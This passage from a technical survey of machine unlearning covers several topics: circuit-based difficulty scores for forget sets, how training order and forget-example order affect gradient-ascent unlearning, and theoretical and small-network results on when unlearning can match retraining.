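The circuit-guided difficulty score compares each example's circuit with two reference circuits, one for easy-to-forget examples and one for hard-to-forget examples. To build these, Cheng and colleagues ran an optimization with a GradDiff-style loss and looked for the examples that were easiest to forget (highest loss after unlearning) and hardest to forget (lowest loss). They repeated this with five random seeds and kept the examples that came up every time. They then extracted one circuit for each group from the original model.

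Every circuit is a list of ones and zeros that records which connections it includes. If s_E is a circuit's similarity to the easy reference and s_H its similarity to the hard one, then

difficulty = (1 − s_E) / [ (1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H) ]

An example with s_E = 0.8 and s_H = 0.6 scores 0.2/0.6, or 0.33, which is on the easy side. An example with s_E = 0.98 and s_H = 0.96 gets the same score, although its circuit is almost equally close to both references.

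The researchers used the score to select easy and hard forget sets from TOFU, then ran the same methods on these and on the usual 10% set. The table gives 100 minus the ROUGE score on the forget set, so higher numbers mean more forgetting. The original model scored 22.0.

| Method | Easy set | Usual set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 50.4 | 43.4 | 33.2 |
| NPO | 57.9 | 54.0 | 35.7 |
| SimNPO | 67.3 | 65.5 | 47.9 |
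| UNDIAL | 68.6 | 68.3 | 57.9 |

The hard set was harder to unlearn for every method, including three whose losses were not used to choose the reference examples. This is good evidence that the score reflects more than a weakness of GradDiff. The score also held up with other measures of similarity and barely correlated with text length (−0.02). Cheng and Amiri likewise found a higher barrier in weight space for a hard set than for an easy one.

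Easy examples relied more on connections from the input to early MLPs and between early and middle MLPs, and their circuits heavily reused a small group of connections. Hard examples relied more on connections between deep MLPs, on direct connections from MLPs to the output, and in one case on a route through an attention head. Fewer of their connections recurred from one example to the next. Cheng and colleagues suggest that unlearning can disrupt a compact circuit with a few changes but needs many coordinated changes to disrupt a spread-out one.

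That explanation rests on a correlation, because the researchers compared circuits without altering them. The hard set may also contain answers that are easier to guess. "Genre" is among the most frequent words in both sets, but it appears 45 times in the hard set and 28 times in the easy one, and a model could often infer an author's genre from the titles in a question. A retrained model's ROUGE score on each set would show how much of the difference comes from guessing. The circuit score also had a correlation of −0.27 with another measure of difficulty, based on how much small changes to the weights affect an example's probability, so examples that are harder by one measure tend slightly to be easier by the other.

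The finding is also difficult to reconcile with the 2024 experiments by Hong and colleagues. If fine-tuning works mainly by changing the last layers, examples that depend on those layers should be easy to suppress, yet here they were the hardest. The two studies used different models and different kinds of knowledge, which may explain the conflict. Researchers could test the circuit explanation directly by blocking the deep connections in the original model, running the same unlearning method, and checking whether the hard examples become easier to forget.

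## Theory and small-network studies of when unlearning can match retraining

The only way to find out what retraining a large language model would produce is to retrain it. Linear models and very small networks are simple enough that researchers can sometimes calculate the retrained weights and prove whether an unlearning method can reach them.

### Dependence on training history

Developers usually train language models in stages, for example instruction tuning, then mathematics, then safety. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) ask whether unlearning that ignores the order of those stages can match retraining. They study local unlearning, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set. This includes GA, NPO and SimNPO when run without a retain loss, but excludes GradDiff, SCRUB and RMU because they also use retain data.

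A model with a single weight θ, starting at 0, is enough to show the problem. Stage A pulls θ toward 1, stage B pulls it toward 0, and each stage also penalizes moving away from the weight θ_prev that it started with:

stage A: minimize (θ − 1)² + (θ − θ_prev)²

stage B: minimize θ² + (θ − θ_prev)²

Each stage ends halfway between its starting weight and its target. Training on A and then B moves the weight θ from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.25. Training on B and then A leaves θ at 0, then moves it to 0.5. Retraining to forget B uses only stage A, so the retrained model's weight is 0.5.

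GA raises B's loss, θ², whose gradient is 2θ. With a learning rate of 0.05, each step multiplies θ by 1.1. Seven steps take the A-then-B model from 0.25 to 0.49, almost exactly the retrained weight of 0.5. The B-then-A model was already at 0.5, and the same seven steps take it to 0.97.

A more sophisticated local method would not solve this. A weight of 0.25 could also have come from stage B followed by a stage that pulls toward 0.5. The retrained weight would then be 0.25, and the right number of steps would be zero. The two cases have the same weight and forget set but different correct answers, so a method that uses only the weight and the forget set must get at least one of them wrong.

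Yu and colleagues prove a result for linear regression with many weights. Let Δ₀ be the difference between the weights of two models that trained on the same stages in opposite orders. After t steps of GA on k forget examples, the difference is

Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ₀, with M = (2η/k) XᵀX

where the rows of X are the forget-set inputs, I is the identity matrix and η is the learning rate. The part of the difference that lies along the forget-set inputs grows exponentially, and the part at right angles to them never changes. In the one-weight example, M is 0.1, so the gap of 0.25 grows to about 29 after 50 steps. Once the two models' predictions are far enough apart, they can't both be close to the same retrained model. Yu and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: using only forget-set gradients, ignoring the training history, and matching retraining.

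The theorem covers gradient ascent (GA) on a squared loss, with both models taking the same number of steps, and it guarantees a large gap only after enough steps. Language models should not diverge exponentially like this, because GA's gradient with respect to a token's logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude, whereas the gradient of a squared loss keeps growing with the error. NPO drifts even more slowly than GA. Whether order matters over a short unlearning run therefore needs to be tested experimentally.

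#### Tests on Llama and Qwen

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five models, three from the Llama family and two from Qwen, with between 1 and 14 billion weights. They trained each model in four stages, using general instructions, TOFU's invented authors, school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 4,500 refusals to answer unsafe questions. The refusals, which were the forget set, came first, second, third or last, while the other three stages stayed in the same order. Retraining without the refusals should therefore produce the same model for all four versions.

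Each version then went through one pass of GA, NPO or SimNPO. The table shows how far the log-probability of a refusal fell in Llama-3.1-8B and the percentage-point change in GSM8K accuracy in Qwen2.5-14B.

| Position of the refusal stage | Fall for refusals, Llama 8B: GA, NPO, SimNPO | GSM8K change, Qwen 14B: GA, NPO, SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9, 2.2, 1.8 | +5.9, +3.4, −9.9 |
| Second | 7.2, 2.2, 1.7 | −7.5, −4.6, −14.9 |
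| Third | 8.2, 3.4, 1.7 | −22.5, −23.5, −26.8 |
| Last | 2.9, 0.7, 0.7 | +0.7, +3.5, +17.2 |

With every method, the change in GSM8K accuracy differed by more than 20 points between orders for both Qwen 14B and Llama 13B. The published scores for Llama 13B all show gains, of 12 to 37 points, perhaps because the safety stage had made the model refuse ordinary problems too.

Forgetting was slowest when the refusals came last in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect. It may be partly because a freshly trained answer has a probability close to 1, where GA's gradient is weakest. This can't be the full explanation, because some versions of the two smaller Llama models gave nearly identical predictions before unlearning and still diverged. Slower forgetting often, but not always, came with less damage elsewhere. At a higher learning rate, the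 smaller Qwen model both forgot most slowly and lost the most utility when the refusals came last.

Training order can also affect how far forgetting spreads. In a separate test, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on a refusal and two differently worded compliant answers to each of 40 unsafe requests, using all six possible orders. They then applied GA to one of the two compliant wordings. In the two models that had learned the targeted wording first, both wordings became less likely than the refusal. In the other four, only the targeted wording became less likely. The test covered one model and 40 requests, so the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

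These experiments agree with the theorem that order matters, and they show the effect within a few steps. They don't measure distance to a retrained model, so how close the best version came is unknown. The researchers repeated the main test with different random seeds only on the smallest Qwen model. The effect of order was clear there at first, but results varied more between seeds as unlearning continued. Most methods in practical use also train on retain data, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

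### The order of the forget examples

Order also matters within an unlearning run. GA usually works through the forget set in small batches, and each step starts from the weights that the previous step left. Suppose the gradient is θ for one example and 1 for another. With a learning rate of 0.1, a GA step on the first multiplies θ by 1.1, and a step on the second adds 0.1. Starting from 1, multiplying first gives 1.2 and adding first gives 1.21. In general, two steps on examples a and b, taken in opposite orders, end up apart by about

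η² (H_b g_a − H_a g_b)

where g is an example's gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives of its loss. The difference is small for one pair of steps but can build up over many.

*On the Path Dependence of Gradient Ascent-Based Unlearning* (2026), a workshop paper, reports experiments on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet that varied the order of the forget examples. With the same examples and number of steps, different orders gave very different trade-offs between forgetting and retained accuracy. Sorting the examples by the model's uncertainty, the loss or the size of the gradient consistently led to one extreme or another, while random orders gave widely varying results.

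Kumar, Nadimi and Gogineni (2026), in *Controlling Path Dependence in Gradient Ascent Unlearning through Forget-Set Ordering*, recommend first unlearning the examples the model is least uncertain about. In two kinds of image classifier and in text classifiers, this order kept more accuracy on the retain set than a random order did, while still forgetting effectively. They suggest that leaving the uncertain examples until last reduces early drift in the weights.

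Using the whole forget set at every step would avoid this problem, but large language models usually need batches. Neither paper tests models that generate text. For classifiers, at least, a comparison between GA and another method should average over several orders, since the result of a single run may depend on the order used.

### When one step of gradient ascent works

GA can provably succeed under the right conditions. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, study classifiers with two labels, +1 and −1. They build on earlier proofs that long training on such data pushes the weights toward a solution of

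minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i N(θ, x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i

where y_i is the label and N(θ, x_i) is the network's raw output. In words, training looks for the smallest weights that classify every example with a margin of at least 1. At a solution, the weights satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard set of equations for problems with constraints. One of them is

θ = Σ_i λ_i y_i ∇N(θ, x_i), with every λ_i ≥ 0

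so the weights are a sum with one term for each training example. A GA step on one example moves the weights in exactly the direction of that example's term. If the step has the right size, it subtracts the term and leaves the rest.

In a linear model, the gradient ∇N is just the input. Take three inputs, all with the label +1:

x₁ = (1, 0, 0), x₂ = (0, 1, 0), x₃ = (0, 0, 1)

The solution is (1, 1, 1). Subtracting the term for x₃ leaves (1, 1, 0), the same solution that retraining on x₁ and x₂ would give. If x₃ is instead (0.6, 0, 0.8), it overlaps with x₁, and both have λ = 0.625 while x₂ keeps λ = 1. Subtracting the term for x₃ then leaves (0.625, 1, 0), about 13 degrees away from the retrained solution. Retraining would raise the λ for x₁ back to 1, which a single GA step on x₃ doesn't do.

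The proofs therefore require nearly orthogonal inputs. Melamed and colleagues call unlearning successful if the new weights point in almost the same direction as some set of weights that nearly satisfies the KKT conditions for the remaining data. For linear models, they also prove that the new weights point in almost the same direction as the retrained solution. For two-layer ReLU networks, they prove only that unlearning meets the KKT criterion. Such a network can have many KKT points, and retraining might reach a different one. Melamed and colleagues describe their criterion as necessary but not sufficient for matching retraining.

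The condition on the data is very strict. With m examples and n neurons, the dot product of any two inputs must be at most 0.01/(4mn), which is 0.0000025 for 10 examples and 100 neurons. Random inputs of length 1 in d dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√d, so they would need around 160 billion dimensions to meet the condition. The condition is probably stricter than necessary. Melamed and colleagues ran a small experiment with 10 examples in 1,000 dimensions, and the step size from their theorem still left the network close to satisfying the KKT conditions for the remaining data, while much larger or smaller steps did worse.

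They also show that the method works for several examples at once if each has its own step size, and that the unlearned network still classifies new examples correctly when the data come from two well-behaved clusters.

These findings are consistent with the result on training order. Melamed and colleagues start from a model that nearly satisfies the KKT conditions for all of its data, and a linear model has only one solution to reach. In the one-weight example, by contrast, each stage stopped at a compromise that depended on the training before it.

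Large language models violate most of the assumptions. They have many layers, and they don't fit most of their pretraining text nearly well enough to be close to a KKT point. Their training examples also overlap heavily, as with 20 questions about one invented author. The idea that there is a right amount of GA does fit the TOFU experiments by Zhang and colleagues, where the unlearned model came closest to the retrained model after six GA steps and then moved away.

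#### When forget and retain data overlap

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, work out what happens when the forget and retain sets are similar. They study methods that combine ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set, as GradDiff and NegGrad+ do. Take a model with one weight w, and let all the training examples be identical, each with the loss e^(−w). With a small penalty on the size of the weight, the original model minimizes

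e^(−w) + 0.05w²

and ends at w ≈ 1.75. Deleting half the examples doesn't change the average loss, so the retrained model is also at 1.75. But the combined method subtracts the average forget loss from the average retain loss, and the two cancel. Only the penalty remains, and it takes w to zero. Doing nothing would have matched retraining perfectly.

Using retain data therefore isn't enough to make gradient ascent (GA) match retraining, although the theorem by Yu and colleagues leaves that possibility open. In less extreme versions of this model, the combined method and retraining still move the weight in opposite directions from its original value, so stopping early doesn't help either.

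Further training on the retain set may not repair the damage. In another example, a small classifier is trained on 14 points at four positions on a line: five negatives at −1, four positives at 1, one negative at 3 and four positives at 4. The original model misclassifies only the point at 3. Retraining without two of the positives at 4 gives the same solution, which classifies 11 of the remaining 12 points correctly. With the combined method, the two forgotten points cancel the two retained points at the same position. The model then switches to a boundary that classifies the point at 3 correctly but misclassifies the two remaining positives at 4. Fine-tuning can't escape this boundary because it is a local minimum of the retain loss.

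An experiment on CIFAR-10 compared the predictions of 100 unlearned classifiers with those of 100 retrained ones. For most forget sets and settings, GA and the combined method either barely changed the model or broke it. Some GA runs successfully forgot 10 random images, but only with a learning rate and stopping point that had to be chosen by comparison with retrained models. On one unusual forget set, the combined method brought the predictions closer to those of retrained models without breaking the model, but it used about 25% of the computation of retraining to remove 0.2% of the data.

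### Features that only retraining learns

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* that matching retraining can require learning something new as well as removing something from the original model.

The example has two features that can each predict a label of +1 or −1. The shortcut is a single number that always has the same sign as the label. The core feature is a pair of numbers whose signs either match or differ. Matching signs mean a label of +1 in the retain set and −1 in the forget set.

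Suppose the forget set is 10% of the data. The researchers scale the pairs so that their product is ±0.1 in the retain set and ±0.9 in the forget set. Averaged over all the data, the product's usefulness for predicting the label is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

so the original model learns only the shortcut. Once the forget set is gone, the core feature works for every remaining example. A retrained model learns it, and with enough training it outweighs the shortcut completely. The same construction works however small the forget set is.

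Dolgova and colleagues then derive exact formulas for where three unlearning methods end up in a simple, small network. Random labeling doesn't match retraining. The shortcut ends up 4.5 times as strong as the core feature with a forget set of 10%, and about 50 times as strong with 1%. Adding fine-tuning on the retain set doesn't change this ratio.

GA eventually reaches the retrained model's balance of features. The retain set's rule for the core feature gives the wrong label on the forget set, so raising the loss there teaches the model that rule while weakening the shortcut. But GA has to undo a strong shortcut first, while retraining builds up the core feature from almost nothing. If the shortcut is strong enough, or the network's initial weights small enough, GA needs nearly as much training time as retraining. It could still save computation, because a pass over a small forget set takes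 less than a pass over the retain set. However, nothing in GA's loss stops it at the right balance, and continuing would make the shortcut count against the correct label.

#### Why features matter if the outputs agree

Two models can give the same output from features of different strength. Suppose one model multiplies a last-layer weight of 1 by a feature of 1, and another multiplies a weight of 0.5 by a feature of 2. Both output 1. If each last layer then takes one training step, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient of −1 with respect to the output, its weight increases by 0.1 times the feature. The first model now outputs 1.1 × 1 = 1.1 and the second outputs 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. Dolgova and colleagues prove more generally that if two models agree on a set of inputs, and still agree after one such step on any of them, their features must have the same structure on those inputs.

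#### Experiments on image classifiers

To look for this in practice, the researchers trained a small image transformer on CIFAR-100 and removed 20 of the 100 classes. They compared eight unlearning methods with retraining, using 20 random seeds for each. A feature here is a pattern of responses to the test images that appears among a model's principal components. The discrepancy measures how much of the retrained models' features has no counterpart in the unlearned models, giving more weight to stronger features. It ranges from 0 (nothing missing) to 1 (everything missing).

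They then froze each model's features and trained a new last layer to recognize flower species, a task none of the models had seen. The methods new to this comparison are influence unlearning, which estimates the effect of deleting the data; representation unlearning, which changes the features directly; AMUN, which uses adversarial examples; and LTD, an earlier method from two of the same researchers.

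| Model | Missing features, on flower images | Accuracy on flowers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.000 | 90.3 |
| Original | 0.049 | 89.7 |
| Influence unlearning | 0.050 | 89.7 |
| Representation unlearning | 0.079 | 85.6 |
| LTD | 0.099 | 85.5 |
| SalUn | 0.134 | 80.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.139 | 79.6 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.144 | 84.4 |
| AMUN | 0.151 | 78.0 |
| Random labeling | 0.160 | 75.5 |

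Except for NegGrad+, accuracy falls steadily as more features are lost. The original model scores near the top because it has lost none, so this test measures what a method destroyed, not whether it forgot. Influence unlearning also scores well because its features hardly differ from the original's.

To test forgetting, the researchers trained a new last layer on the retain set and half of the forget set, then tested it on the whole forget set. Models whose features differed more from the retrained model's also differed more from it in accuracy. The original model and influence unlearning formed a separate group, in which the old features made the forgotten classes easy to recover. Some methods stayed close to the original model and others moved far from it, but on the forget set none came close to the retrained model.

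Changing the features directly gave stronger evidence. For SalUn, adding back the missing features recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers and on a similar test with pets, while adding random features did not. Adding the missing features and removing those that retrained models lack also brought the relearning results closer to those of retraining. A control with the same removals but random additions also helped, though less. The added features were copied from retrained models, so some improvement was expected, and this can't be used as an unlearning method without retraining first.

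The exact cancellation in the theoretical example is unlikely in real data, but retrained CIFAR-100 models did gain features that the original models lacked, about as much as they lost. Dolgova and colleagues did not test language models. The closest evidence for language models is Lee and colleagues' experiment, in which a model with nearly the same outputs as a retrained one still relearned Korean much faster.

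### Reading an erased rule from the weights

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks whose stored knowledge can be read directly from the first layer's weights. The networks are trained to evaluate logical formulas. An input is a list of true and false values, and the formula is true if at least one of its clauses is, such as "x₁ and x₅ and x₈ and x₁₂ are all true". Each clause stands for one piece of knowledge. Some neurons detect a clause through large positive weights on its variables, and others suppress false positives.

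They used three methods to make a network forget one or two clauses: GA, task-vector subtraction, and distillation, which trains a new network from random weights to copy the old one on data without the forgotten clause. They chose settings where the network no longer detected the target clause but still detected the others. Then they fine-tuned the network for up to 60 epochs on examples of the target clause, all the clauses, or only the other clauses. For formulas whose clauses share no variables, the table gives the median number of epochs until the network again detected the target clause 80% of the time.

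| Method | Change in clause weights (cosine distance) | Target clause | All clauses | Other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.000 to 0.002 | 7 | 9 | 37, but 54% of runs never recovered |
| Task-vector subtraction | 0.004 to 0.017 | 10 | 10 | 14, but 17% of runs never recovered |
| Distillation | about 1 | 17 | No recovery | No recovery |

GA and task-vector subtraction barely changed the clause's pattern in the weights, but a small change can be enough to hide a clause. For example, a neuron might have a weight of 1 on each of four variables and fire when their sum exceeds 3.5, so all four must be true. If every weight drops to 0.85, the sum can reach only 3.4 and the neuron never fires. The four weights are still equal, so their direction hasn't changed and the cosine distance between the old and new weights is zero. Raising each weight by 0.03 would restore the clause.

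The erased clause could return even when the fine-tuning data contained no examples of it. This happened more often when clauses shared variables, with the share of GA runs that recovered the clause rising from 46% to 83% and every task-vector run recovering it. Distilled networks almost never recovered it, though 6% did when variables were shared.

Kodama and colleagues also measured the direction in which the weights moved during recovery. After task-vector subtraction, nearly all of the movement was along the line between the erased and original weights. For clauses of this size, only about 30% to 40% of a random movement would be along that line. They conclude that fine-tuning reverses the erasure instead of disturbing it at random. However, the measure ignores sign, so moving further from the original weights would score just as high, although the clause's return makes that unlikely.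 The score would also be high if erasure and recovery both changed all of a clause's weights by equal amounts, which the symmetry between its variables makes more likely.

The recovery times are also flawed because they count only correct detections, so a network that had started to answer "true" to everything would also pass. The large cosine distance for distillation is weak evidence too, since a new network can keep the same clause in a different neuron. The clause's slow return is better evidence that distillation removed it. The student in this case is close to a retrained model because it never saw an example of the clause.

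In a large language model, one neuron often responds to many unrelated things, and nobody can list the weights that hold a given fact. Still, the results from larger networks agree with those from small ones. Hong and colleagues found that fine-tuning methods left concept vectors almost unchanged, and Siddiqui and colleagues found that classifiers recovered forgotten images from retain data alone. Lee and colleagues also found that distillation into random weights slowed relearning.
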